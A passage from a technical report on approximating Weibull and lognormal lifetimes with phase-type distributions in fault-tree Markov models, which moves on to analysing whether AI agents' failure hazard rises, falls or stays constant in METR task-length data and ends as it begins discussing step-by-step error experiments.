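with equality only if all the phases have the same mean. The harder part is showing that branches, early exits and loops cannot do better. O'Cinneide (1991), in *Phase-Type Distributions and Majorization*, strengthened the result. Among lifetimes with n phases and a given mean, the Erlang has the smallest average of every convex function of the lifetime, not only of its square.

To apply the bound, we need the squared coefficient of variation c² of the target. For a Weibull with shape k it is

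c² = Γ(1 + 2/k)/Γ(1 + 1/k)² − 1

and for a lognormal it is exp(s²) − 1. Neither depends on the time scale. The minimum number of phases is 1/c², rounded up.

| Lifetime | c² | 1/c² | Minimum phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape 2 | 0.273 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Weibull, shape 3 | 0.132 | 7.6 | 8 |
| Weibull, shape 5 | 0.052 | 19.1 | 20 |
| Lognormal, s = 0.5 | 0.284 | 3.5 | 4 |

For a large shape parameter k, c² is close to π²/(6k²), so the minimum number of phases grows roughly as 0.6k². Doubling k therefore about quadruples the minimum number of phases.

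Phase models whose lifetimes have an upper limit can need fewer phases. *Moment Bounds of PH Distributions with Infinite or Finite Support* gives the bound for this related class as 1/(m(m + 2)) with m phases, which would permit as few as four phases for the Weibull with shape 5. But a fault-tree tool that builds ordinary Markov chains cannot use these models, because a Markov chain with constant rates can always take longer than any given limit.

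A fit with enough phases to match the variance may still not match higher moments. *Extending Causal Metamodeling to a non-Markovian Queue* (2026) describes a method that tries to match n moments with n phases in series. With three or more phases, the equations often have no solution, in which case the method minimizes the weighted errors in the moments.

### Why matched moments miss early failures

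In the running example, the four-phase Erlang's failure probability was about 8 times too low at time 0.1 because it grows as t⁴ for small t, while the Weibull's grows as t². The error grows as 1/t² as the mission gets shorter, reaching a factor of about 600 at time 0.01. In general, the probability of completing n phases with rate μ in a short time t is about (μt)ⁿ/n!, so adding phases in series makes the error worse.

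Redundancy increases the error. A hot pair's failure probability is the square of a single unit's, so the result at time 0.1 is about 70 times too low. With a cold spare, the result is about 580 times too low because the two lifetimes in series make eight phases.

One remedy, already used for shape 2, is to fit only the mission interval. For a Weibull with scale 1 and a whole-number shape k, an Erlang with k phases and rate (k!)^(1/k) gives a failure probability with the correct leading term at small times, t^k. Shapes 2, 3 and 5 then need 2, 3 and 5 phases, whereas matching the variance takes 4, 8 and 20. At time 0.1, the failure probability of one unit is about 8%, 13% and 19% too low. The fit is poor at later times, so the analyst must repeat it for a longer mission.

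The other remedy is to let some components fail after fewer phases. Suppose a unit has four phases in series, each with rate μ, and starts in the third phase with probability p and in the first otherwise. Its early failure probability is about pμ²t²/2, which equals t² if p = 2/μ². The mean life is (4 − 2p)/μ, and setting this to 0.886 gives μ = 4.27 and p = 0.11. The squared coefficient of variation is then 0.292, close to the target of 0.273. This fit uses no more phases than the plain Erlang.

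| Quantity | Exact | Four phases in series | Two phases fitted to the mission | Four phases with early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean life | 0.886 | 0.886 | 1.414 | 0.886 |
| One unit, t = 0.01 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.67 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.91 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.73 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One unit, t = 0.1 | 9.95 × 10⁻³ | 1.21 × 10⁻³ | 9.11 × 10⁻³ | 8.44 × 10⁻³ |
| Hot pair, t = 0.1 | 9.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.46 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.12 × 10⁻⁵ |
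| Cold spare, t = 0.1 | 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.86 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.49 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One unit, t = 1 | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.413 | 0.651 |

Both remedies bring the results for the hot pair and the cold spare within 30% of the exact answer. The remedy in the last column is the better choice if the same tree will be used for several mission lengths.

### Long tails and steep starts

A lognormal lifetime is hard to fit with a phase-type distribution at both very short and very long times. Its hazard eventually declines towards zero, whereas a phase-type hazard approaches a positive constant, so any phase-type fit eventually underestimates the probability of survival. The table compares a lognormal (s = 0.5, mean 1) with a four-phase Erlang of the same mean.

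| Event | Lognormal | Four-phase Erlang |
|---|---|---|
| Failure by 0.1 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Survival past 2 | 0.051 | 0.042 |
| Survival past 3 | 0.0072 | 0.0023 |
| Survival past 5 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

At five times the mean life, the Erlang distribution underestimates the fraction of surviving components by a factor of about 80. Adding a slower phase that a few components enter would keep the fit accurate further into the tail, but not indefinitely. *A shiny app for modeling the lifetime in primary breast cancer patients* (2024) mentions inaccurate fits in heavy tails as a reason to develop a modified class of distributions. The far tail matters mainly for repair times, because a few very long repairs can make up much of the average downtime.

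As t approaches zero, a lognormal failure probability falls faster than any power of t, so every phase-type fit overstates it at small enough t. This is the opposite of the early error for the Weibull. The Erlang fit here is more than 100 times too high at time 0.1, though the error is on the safe side.

Phase-type distributions cannot exactly reproduce the hazard of a Weibull lifetime with shape below 1, which is infinite at time zero and then drops steeply, because a phase-type hazard starts at a finite value. *Stable and practical semi-Markov modelling of intermittently-observed data* (2025) compares Weibull hazards with those of five-phase distributions that have the same first three moments. The phase-type hazards miss the sharp early drop, and the same happens with other numbers of phases.

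### Errors in published fits

Lu, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Automated Verification of Weibull Distributions for System Failure Rates*, fitted phase-type distributions to failure data from 1,584 satellites launched between 1990 and 2008. Each subsystem could pass through up to five states, from fully operational to total failure, with Weibull times for most of the transitions. They encoded the fits for the PRISM model checker, using Erlang distributions for rising hazards and hyperexponential distributions for falling ones. In the rising-hazard case they plot, the error in the failure probability is at most 0.05 over the first 15 years. They attribute this error to keeping the number of states small.

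Lu and colleagues do not always use the number of phases given by their own moment formula for Erlang fits, 1/c² rounded to the nearest integer. For one battery transition, with Weibull shape 28.6 and scale 9 years, the formula gives over 500 phases, but they used 20. Their fit gives an 18% chance of this transition within seven years, compared with less than 0.1% for the Weibull. A shape this extreme may reflect only a few failures at similar ages, in which case the Weibull itself is doubtful.

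For a Weibull telemetry transition with shape 2.82 and scale 23 years, the formula gives seven phases, but the team used three, which happens to fit early failures better. The Weibull probability of failure by 2.3 years is 0.15%. Three phases give 0.50%, about three times too high, while seven would give 0.002%, about 80 times too low.

The falling hazards were easier to fit. The method matches the survival probability at pairs of widely spaced times, starting with the longest, and assigns one exponential branch to each pair. The last branch makes the probabilities add up to 1. Four branches were enough, as a fifth made little visible difference. One transition for the gyroscopes and reaction wheels has shape 0.448 and a scale of 12,526 years, and the printed parameters reproduce its 15-year probability of 4.8% almost exactly. They do less well outside the intended range:

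- At 0.1 years, the fit gives 0.20% instead of 0.52%, because its hazard starts at a finite value.
- At 50,000 years, it leaves 0.2% of units without the transition instead of 16%. No satellite operator needs that figure, but it illustrates how suddenly a fit can fail beyond its range.

Lu and colleagues tested each fit in isolation and left combinations of subsystems to future work. This is a significant gap for fault trees because redundancy magnifies fitting errors.

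A fit can also minimize the divergence between the target density and the phase-type density. In *A Swarm-Based Approach to Learning Phase-Type Distributions for Continuous Time Bayesian Networks*, Perreault, Thornton and colleagues used the modified divergence described earlier to fit 225 Weibull and 225 lognormal targets. With three phases and their best search method, the average divergence was 0.050 for the Weibulls and 0.015 for the lognormals. However, the comparison stopped at time 2.5, and some targets extend well past it. For example, the lognormal with m = 1 and s = 1 has more than half of its probability beyond that point. The lower average therefore does not show that lognormals are easier to fit.

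The two-phase fit to a Weibull with shape 1.5 has a divergence of 0.036, and its accuracy depends heavily on the mission length. For a mission of length 0.1, the fitted failure probability is 3% too low. For a mission of length 0.001, it is nearly five times too high, because some components can fail directly from their starting phase, so the fitted probability grows in proportion to t instead of t^1.5.

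Perreault and colleagues also varied the number of phases from one to ten on ten targets. Six phases did significantly better than one or two, but also better than seven or eight. A larger model can represent everything a smaller one can, so the decline must come from the optimizer, which finds good parameter values less often when there are more parameters. With unrestricted transitions between phases, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of phases.

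Okamura and Dohi used many more phases. They used the EM algorithm to fit four distributions with mean 1, minimizing the ordinary divergence. The table gives the results for 10 and 200 phases.

| Target | True c² | Fitted c², 10 / 200 phases | True third moment | Fitted third moment, 10 / 200 phases | Seconds, 10 / 200 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, regular | 0.1 | 0.117 / 0.100 | 1.301 | 1.370 / 1.301 | 3 / 26 |
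| Weibull, variable | 2 | 1.985 / 2.000 | 16.42 | 15.91 / 16.41 | 10 / 395 |
| Lognormal, regular | 0.1 | 0.100 / 0.100 | 1.331 | 1.320 / 1.331 | 4 / 56 |
| Lognormal, variable | 2 | 1.942 / 1.981 | 27.0 | 22.0 / 24.5 | 63 / 749 |

By Aldous and Shepp's bound, the two regular targets need at least ten phases, and only an Erlang attains this minimum. The lognormal fit is almost exactly that Erlang. The Weibull fit has a larger variance than its target because a ten-phase Erlang has the wrong shape, which would increase the divergence more than the excess variance does.

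The variable lognormal is the hardest case. Even with 200 phases, the third moment is about 9% too low, and the error was larger with 100 phases than with 50. Very long lifetimes contribute a lot to the third moment but little to the divergence the algorithm minimizes, so the algorithm can fit them poorly.

A phase-type model can fit the third moment poorly and still give an accurate answer. Okamura and Dohi used the four distributions as repair times for two machines that share one repair facility, and calculated the probability over time that at least one machine was working. The curves for 100 and 200 phases were practically the same. For the two more variable distributions, a phase-type model that matched the first three moments gave very different curves. Over a short period, the likely repair times affect the result more than the rare long ones that dominate the third moment.

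*One cut-point phase-type distributions in Reliability* (2025) reports that the best phase-type fit to a set of measurements on resistive memory devices had 128 phases and was still unsatisfactory.

### How the states multiply

The chain records which phase each component is in or that it has failed, so m components with n phases each need up to (n + 1)^m states. Five components with constant failure rates need 2⁵ = 32 states, but five with eight phases each, the minimum for a Weibull with shape 3, need 9⁵ = 59,049. A priority-AND gate can add more states because the chain may also have to record the order in which components fail.

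Fitting only the early part of the lifetime can make the chain much smaller, reducing the eight phases to three and the number of states to 4⁵ = 1,024. Cold spares also keep the chain small, because only the unit in service ages, so their phase counts add instead of multiplying. A primary and four cold spares with eight phases each need only 41 states.

The third is symmetry. If the units are identical and interchangeable, the chain only has to track how many units are in each phase. For n units with m phases each, the number of states is then the binomial coefficient C(m + n, m), or 1,287 for five units with eight phases.

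Solution time also depends on the phases' rates. The usual solution method, uniformization, replaces continuous time with steps at random times, whose average rate is at least that of the fastest phase. The number of steps is therefore roughly the fastest rate times the mission length. In the gyroscope fit by Lu and colleagues, the fastest phase is about 7,500 times faster than the slowest, so following the slow phase to its end takes thousands of steps. Okamura and Dohi say their algorithm slows down on highly variable lifetimes because the rates are so spread out.

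### Removing redundant phases

Many of these states are unnecessary if the analyst wants only the distribution of the time to system failure. Pulungan and Hermanns developed an algorithm that removes phases from an acyclic phase-type model without changing its distribution. It first rearranges the chain into the standard form, with phases in series and in order of increasing rate.

The algorithm then works with the Laplace transform of the lifetime. An exponential phase with rate λ has transform 1/L(λ), where L(λ) = (s + λ)/λ, and the transforms of phases in series multiply. The transform of the whole lifetime is therefore a fraction whose denominator has one factor L(λ) for each phase and whose numerator depends on the starting probabilities. If a factor also divides the numerator, it cancels, and its phase may be redundant.

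A two-phase example shows this. Suppose a component has a phase with rate 1 followed by one with rate 3. It starts in the first with probability 2/3 and in the second with probability 1/3. Its transform is

(2/3)/(L(1)L(3)) + (1/3)/L(3) = (2/3 + L(1)/3) / (L(1)L(3))

Since L(1) = s + 1, the numerator is (s + 3)/3, which is L(3). It cancels and leaves 1/L(1), so the lifetime is exponential with rate 1. Lumping, the more common technique, merges states with matching behaviour. It would not work here because the component can fail from only one of the two phases.

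For each phase in turn, the algorithm:

1. Checks whether the numerator is zero at s = −λ, which means that the factor cancels.
2. Solves a set of linear equations for the starting probabilities of the remaining phases.
3. Removes the phase if none of these probabilities is negative.

For the maximum or minimum of Erlang lifetimes, the resulting phase-type model has the fewest possible states. Pulungan and Hermanns proved that this is almost always true for other acyclic lifetimes as well. The exceptions require exact coincidences between rates, which have probability zero if the parameters vary continuously.

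They tested the method on the static tree with three processors, two memories and a bus. The computation times cover all the intermediate reductions.

| Phases per component | States before reduction | States after | Computation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37,625 | 114 | Under 3 seconds |
| 10 | 1,596,000 | 249 | About 22 seconds |
| 20 | 81,488,000 | 519 | 5 minutes |
| 100 | Over 10¹² | 2,679 | 64 hours |

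Because the tool shrinks the chain after every gate, the largest intermediate chain in the last row has only 208,500 states. Each extra phase per component adds 27 states to the final chain, while the size of the original chain grows with the sixth power of the number of phases.

The same kind of count applies to five identical eight-phase units under an AND gate. The system's failure probability is F(t)⁵, where 1 − F(t) is exp(−λt) times a polynomial of degree 7. Expanding this gives terms in exp(−jλt) for j from 1 to 5, each multiplied by a polynomial of degree 7j. Each term needs 7j + 1 phases, for a total of 110. The table includes the failed state in every count.

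| Five hot units | Phases each | Every unit tracked separately | Identical units counted by phase | After reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 | 32 | 6 | 6 |
| Weibull, shape 2 | 4 | 3,125 | 126 | 51 |
| Weibull, shape 3 | 8 | 59,049 | 1,287 | 111 |
| Weibull, shape 5 | 20 | 4,084,101 | 53,130 | 291 |

The reduction also works on chains from dynamic fault trees. Pulungan applied it to a fault-tolerant computer in which four to six network elements connect groups of processors. Each group has a cold spare, and a failed network element disables every processor attached to it. All the components had constant failure rates, and lumping had already compressed the chains. The algorithm still reduced them from 64 to 20 states, from 390 to 40, and from 1,727 to 63. Reducing the largest chain took more than five hours, far longer than it would normally take to solve it directly, so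 the reduction is worthwhile only if the analyst will reuse the result many times or build it into a larger model.

The computing time grew faster than the theoretical rate, the cube of the number of states, because the program uses exact fractions whose numerators and denominators keep getting longer. Pulungan suggests using the algorithm only if the largest intermediate chain has no more than about 300,000 states. When the components differ, the size of the reduced chain still grows exponentially with the number of components, but only linearly with the number of phases in each.

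The states of a reduced chain also no longer show which phase each component is in. The analyst cannot tell which pump is worn or which processor has failed, and so cannot add a repair, an inspection or a shared spare afterwards.

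## Whether AI agents fail at a constant rate: evidence from task-length data

Phase-type and semi-Markov models both need a lifetime distribution as input. An analyst can often get one for a pump from failure records. For AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task over many steps, researchers disagree about whether the hazard rate rises, falls or stays constant. Most of the debate concerns data from METR, a research non-profit, on how an agent's success at a task relates to the time a person needs to complete it.

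### What METR measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. To measure length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

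Each agent attempts each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a log-logistic curve to the results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

S(t) is the probability of completing a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success declines with length. The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Horizons have grown quickly since then, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks. The analyses below use METR's two earlier data releases, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228.

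In reliability terms, the task length is the mission length, and S(t) is the probability of surviving the mission. The comparison is only approximate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty, and when agents complete a task, they typically do so several times faster than people. Also, unlike a pump's record, which gives its age at failure, these data show only whether an agent had failed by the end of a task, and each task has only one length.

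### A constant hazard and a half-life

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes the simplest survival model for these data, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. The chance of success on a task of length t is then S(t) = exp(−λt), and the agent's 50% horizon is a half-life. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

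The model has a plausible mechanism. Suppose a task is a long series of subtasks and the agent must succeed at every one. Suppose also that failures are independent and the chance of failing at a subtask depends only on its length. The probability of success then declines exponentially with the task's length, however the task is divided. If this mechanism is right, agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

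A constant hazard λ implies that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The exponential curve fitted the data for six agents about as well overall as the log-logistic, with one fewer parameter, though the fit was judged from plots and not formally tested. Ord also noted that the 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling every 212 and 213 days respectively. A steady decline in λ from one model to the next would produce such similar doubling times, but so would any curve that keeps its shape while its time scale stretches.

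The constant-hazard model did not fit the human data. People's success rate was about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4%. The human data therefore depart from a constant hazard even more than Ord's figure implies.

### The case for a falling hazard

Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton from the previous month. Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord knew that an extra parameter always improves a curve's fit, but found it convincing that every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. Newer models differed from older ones mainly in the scale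 parameter, with little change in shape.

A falling hazard makes sense for this kind of work. An agent that has misread the instructions or lacks a necessary skill will probably fail early. One that has got far into a task has shown that its plan works and may also have learned enough about the problem to catch its own errors. If people are better than agents at learning to catch their errors as they work, that would explain their lower shape parameter.

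The Weibull shape parameter makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a constant hazard completes 6% of four-hour tasks and reaches 99% reliability on tasks of 52 seconds. With the same horizon and a shape of 0.6, it completes 20% of four-hour tasks but reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about three seconds.

METR's log-logistic curve fits about as well as the Weibull, and Ord acknowledges that it fits slightly better in Hamilton's analysis. In a METR note on the effect of modelling assumptions (2026), Alexander Barry left out one family of related tasks at a time and predicted its results from the other families. The Weibull and most versions of the log-logistic did about equally well, and a log-logistic with the same slope for every AI model did best.

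The choice between a Weibull and a log-logistic curve matters greatly at high reliability. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's, and concludes that such horizons are deeply uncertain. The size of this gap depends on how the curves were matched. If both have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the 99% horizon is 20 seconds for the Weibull and 36 seconds for the log-logistic, less than a twofold difference. A 20-fold gap therefore means that the fitted curves already differ at lower success rates. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

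Failures on very easy tasks also affect the fitted shape parameter. When Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Occasional failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the curve, which lowers the shape parameter in a Weibull fit. Some of the apparent fall in the hazard may come from these failures rather than from how agents behave late in a long task.

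### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

A more basic objection is that the curve pools many different tasks. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour, and half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1. The pooled success rate and hazard are

S(t) = ½ exp(−t) + ½ exp(−0.1t)

h(t) = (exp(−t) + 0.1 exp(−0.1t)) / (exp(−t) + exp(−0.1t))

| Task length | Success rate | Pooled hazard per hour | Hard tasks as a share of successes |
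|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.55 | 50% |
| 1 hour | 64% | 0.36 | 29% |
| 2 hours | 48% | 0.23 | 14% |
| 4 hours | 34% | 0.12 | 3% |
| 8 hours | 22% | 0.10 | Under 0.1% |

The pooled hazard falls from 0.55 towards 0.1, even though each task's hazard is constant. This is the hyperexponential distribution again, with tasks in place of components. A Weibull curve through the success rates at one and four hours has a shape parameter of 0.62, close to where Ord says the models cluster.

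Ord had warned in a footnote to the 2025 paper that averaging over tasks with different constant hazards would make the hazard appear to decline. The later post does not discuss this. The human curve also pools people of different ability, which adds variation, so its lower shape parameter is only weak evidence that people's hazards fall faster.

Tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty for an agent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, six runs would all have the same result only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result, compared with about 60% expected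 if runs were independent and tasks of equal length were equally hard.

The distinction matters when a fresh agent takes over a half-finished task. If each task has a constant hazard but some tasks are easier than others, the progress so far is evidence that this task is easy, and an easy task has a low hazard for the fresh agent too. But if the hazard fell because the first agent had come to understand the task, its replacement may start again at the high initial rate.

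### Why one curve fits many hazards

Ruiqi Zhao made the objection precise in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a preprint from November. In Zhao's model, the chance of completing a particular task of length t is

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k)

The shape k describes how the hazard changes within a task, and s is a time scale. Z is the task's difficulty, which multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout the task. Z varies from task to task, but its distribution is the same at every task length. METR's curve is the average of p over all values of Z.

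Suppose the hazard within each task is constant, so that k = 1, and Z has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Averaging gives

S(t) = ∫ exp(−z) exp(−zt/s) dz = 1 / (1 + t/s)

with the integral taken from 0 to infinity. This is exactly METR's log-logistic curve with β = 1 and h = s. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, the ratio observed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Constant hazards that differ between tasks therefore reproduce that ratio better than the single constant hazard that Ord first proposed.

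A rising hazard can produce the same curve if task difficulty varies more. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from a within-task shape k if and only if k is at least β. The same holds for a Weibull curve, with its fitted shape in place of β. Variation between tasks can flatten the pooled curve but not steepen it. A fitted shape of 0.6 therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. Collecting more single runs would not help, because even a perfectly measured curve would fit all three.

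The lower limit also depends on which curve the analyst fits. For GPT-5 in TH1.0, Zhao estimates β at 1.11, which within this model would rule out a constant or falling hazard. But a Weibull curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons has a shape of 0.91, which would not rule out either. Every model's Weibull shape being below 1 is therefore weaker evidence than Ord took it to be.

### What repeated runs add

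METR's agents attempt most tasks more than once, and Zhao uses the agreement between attempts to separate k from the variation in difficulty. If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z (2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

This equals the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Since the equality holds for every value of Z, it also holds for the averages:

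P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) t)

The curve for two successes is the ordinary curve shifted by 1/k on a log₂ time axis, where each unit is a doubling. A second run doubles the total hazard the agent must survive. A single run would face the same total on a task twice as long if the hazard is constant, less than twice as long if it rises, and more than twice as long if it falls.

The mixture of easy and hard tasks passes this check. At one hour, both runs succeed with probability ½ exp(−2) + ½ exp(−0.2), or 48%, which is also the single-run success rate at two hours. The shift is therefore 1, which correctly indicates constant hazards even though the pooled curve falls.

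The next table compares the three values of k at the 50% horizon, using a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8, which all three can produce.

| Hazard within a task | k | One run succeeds | Both runs succeed | Equivalent length for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% | 2.4 times as long |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% | Twice as long |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% | 1.4 times as long |

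METR's description of GPT-5 allows a rough calculation. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the third of tasks with mixed results, one run succeeds half the time, and two runs both succeed with probability 1/3 + 1/9, or 44%. On a log-logistic curve with β = 1, this corresponds to a shift of 0.32, or k of about 3. Constant hazards would give only 33%. The runs agree so often that difficulty must vary greatly between tasks. With constant hazards, that much variation would make the pooled curve flatter than it is, so in this model the hazard must rise within each task.

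The direction of the result does not depend on the Weibull form. Zhao shows that if the average hazard from the start of a task to time t never rises with t, the shift is at least 1 at every length. A shift reliably below 1 is therefore evidence against both constant and falling hazards.

### Results for leading models

Zhao applied the test to METR's public records of individual runs, about 42,000 in TH1.0 and 24,000 in TH1.1. The two releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications. Five models in TH1.0 and ten in TH1.1 had a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes and counted as frontier models. For these models, estimates of 1/k ranged from 0.24 to 0.45 in TH1.0 and from 0.36 to 0.74 in TH1.1, so every point estimate of k was above 1.

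The table shows the number of frontier models whose 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely below 1, which indicates a rising hazard. The denominators vary because some models had too little data for some analyses.

| Data used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of at least 8 minutes | 4 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
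| Only tasks of at most 4 hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks that people completed under timing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Not possible | 0 of 6 |

No interval in the main analyses lay entirely above 1, for either frontier or weaker models. The repeated runs therefore provide no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, although, as Zhao says, failing to detect a fall is not evidence that there is none.

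Zhao also cites an analysis of the same records by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which compared the 50% horizon for one success with the horizon for four successes in a row. With constant hazards, the one-success horizon would be four times as long. On average it was only about 2.3 times as long in TH1.0 and 2.4 times in TH1.1, which corresponds to 1/k of about 0.6. The agreement suggests that the low estimates do not result from Zhao's fitting method, though both analyses use the same data.

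The evidence for a rising hazard is much weaker in TH1.1 because it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times, whose lengths we have most reason to trust. Smaller samples give wider intervals, which may explain part of the change. But the median estimate of 1/k over all eligible models also moved towards 1, from 0.66 for the full set to 0.78 for tasks with measured times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. Pooling the two kinds of task can also distort the shift if their proportions change with length. Zhao suggests this and errors in human times as possible explanations but could not establish either.

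Human times are certainly noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. How this affects the test depends on the kind of error:

- If the recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, the error inflates 1/k and so hides a rising hazard. A correction for this lowered the median for frontier models in TH1.1 from 0.52 to 0.43.
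- If the true times scatter around the recorded ones, as they might when experts give typical values, the shift does not change and the correction goes too far.
- An error that multiplies every time by the same factor slides both curves along the axis together and leaves 1/k unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.
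- If stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler could not test, the recorded times would be too short for long tasks. This would compress the time axis and make a constant hazard look like a rising one.

The test also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Runs launched together may share a server fault, which makes them agree more often and so looks like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with runs from different batches. In TH1.1, the extra agreement within batches was indistinguishable from zero, and its upper limit of 0.07 was well below the correlation of 0.26 or more needed to bring any frontier model's estimate up to 1. In TH1.0, the range was too wide to be conclusive, so the results there depend on the comparison between batches, which cannot detect a fault that affects every batch.

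The estimates also assume a log-logistic curve and a spread of difficulty that does not change with task length. As a check, Zhao estimated k again from the chance that three runs all succeed. The two estimates differed significantly for 5 of 20 models in TH1.1 and 3 of 31 in TH1.0, so these assumptions hold at best approximately for some agents. Because there are many intervals and no correction for multiple comparisons, a few intervals could also fall below 1 by chance, though it is unlikely that all five in TH1.0 did.

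### Whether a long task is a short one continued

Even if all these assumptions hold, the shape k describes a hazard within a task only if a task that takes a person two hours behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. We cannot test it with METR's data, because no task appears at two lengths. Without it, a k above 1 means only that failure risk grows more than proportionally with human time across tasks, which may be because longer tasks require harder reasoning from the first minute.

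METR's choice of tasks makes a constant hazard doubtful, because the subtask argument for it fits a collection of separate problems much better than it fits METR's typical long task. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since many people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

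Nguyen and Fithian provide more direct evidence that human time is an uneven measure of an agent's exposure to failure. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of all 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though it rose steadily outside that range. If an agent completes 80% of two-minute tasks, it would complete less than 4% of 30-minute tasks if every task had the same constant hazard, and about 21% if hazards were exponentially distributed across tasks. If difficulty is nearly flat over this range, the true figure should be much closer to 80%. The flat stretch also conflicts with the log-logistic curve that Zhao's estimates require. Leaving out tasks under eight minutes removed part of the flat stretch but changed the results little.

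Pranay Mahendrakar reached a related conclusion in *Three hazards under one horizon*, a preprint from October 2026. According to Zhao, it argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic models describe different levels of the same data. For instance, a constant chance of error at each step is compatible with a falling curve across tasks. Mahendrakar finds that the trend in 50% horizons hardly depends on which model is right, but that every forecast of high reliability does depend on it. Mahendrakar recommends publishing the distribution of success rates over repeated attempts at each task.

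There seems to be no published reply to Zhao yet. Both authors say evidence is missing on how one agent performs on the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests cutting a long task off at successive points and running each version repeatedly. Researchers could also insert errors to see whether an agent recovers or goes on to make more.

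## Whether AI agents fail at a constant rate: step-by-step experiments

METR's data show only whether each run succeeded, so Zhao had to infer the hazard within a task from how often repeated runs agree. Experiments that score an agent at every step can show when each error occurs. To interpret them, we need to distinguish the hazard of an agent's first error from its accuracy at a given step, whether or not it erred earlier.

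### First errors and later errors

Let h_t be the chance that an agent makes its first error at step t, given that all its earlier steps were correct. This is the hazard rate of the earlier sections, with steps in place of time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the chance that N steps in a row are correct as

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_N)

With a constant hazard of 1%, this chance falls below one half at step 69.

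Step accuracy, by contrast, covers every run, including those that have already gone wrong. Let S_t be the share of runs with no error before step t, and e_t the error rate at step t in the other runs. The overall error rate at step t is then

S_t h_t + (1 − S_t) e_t

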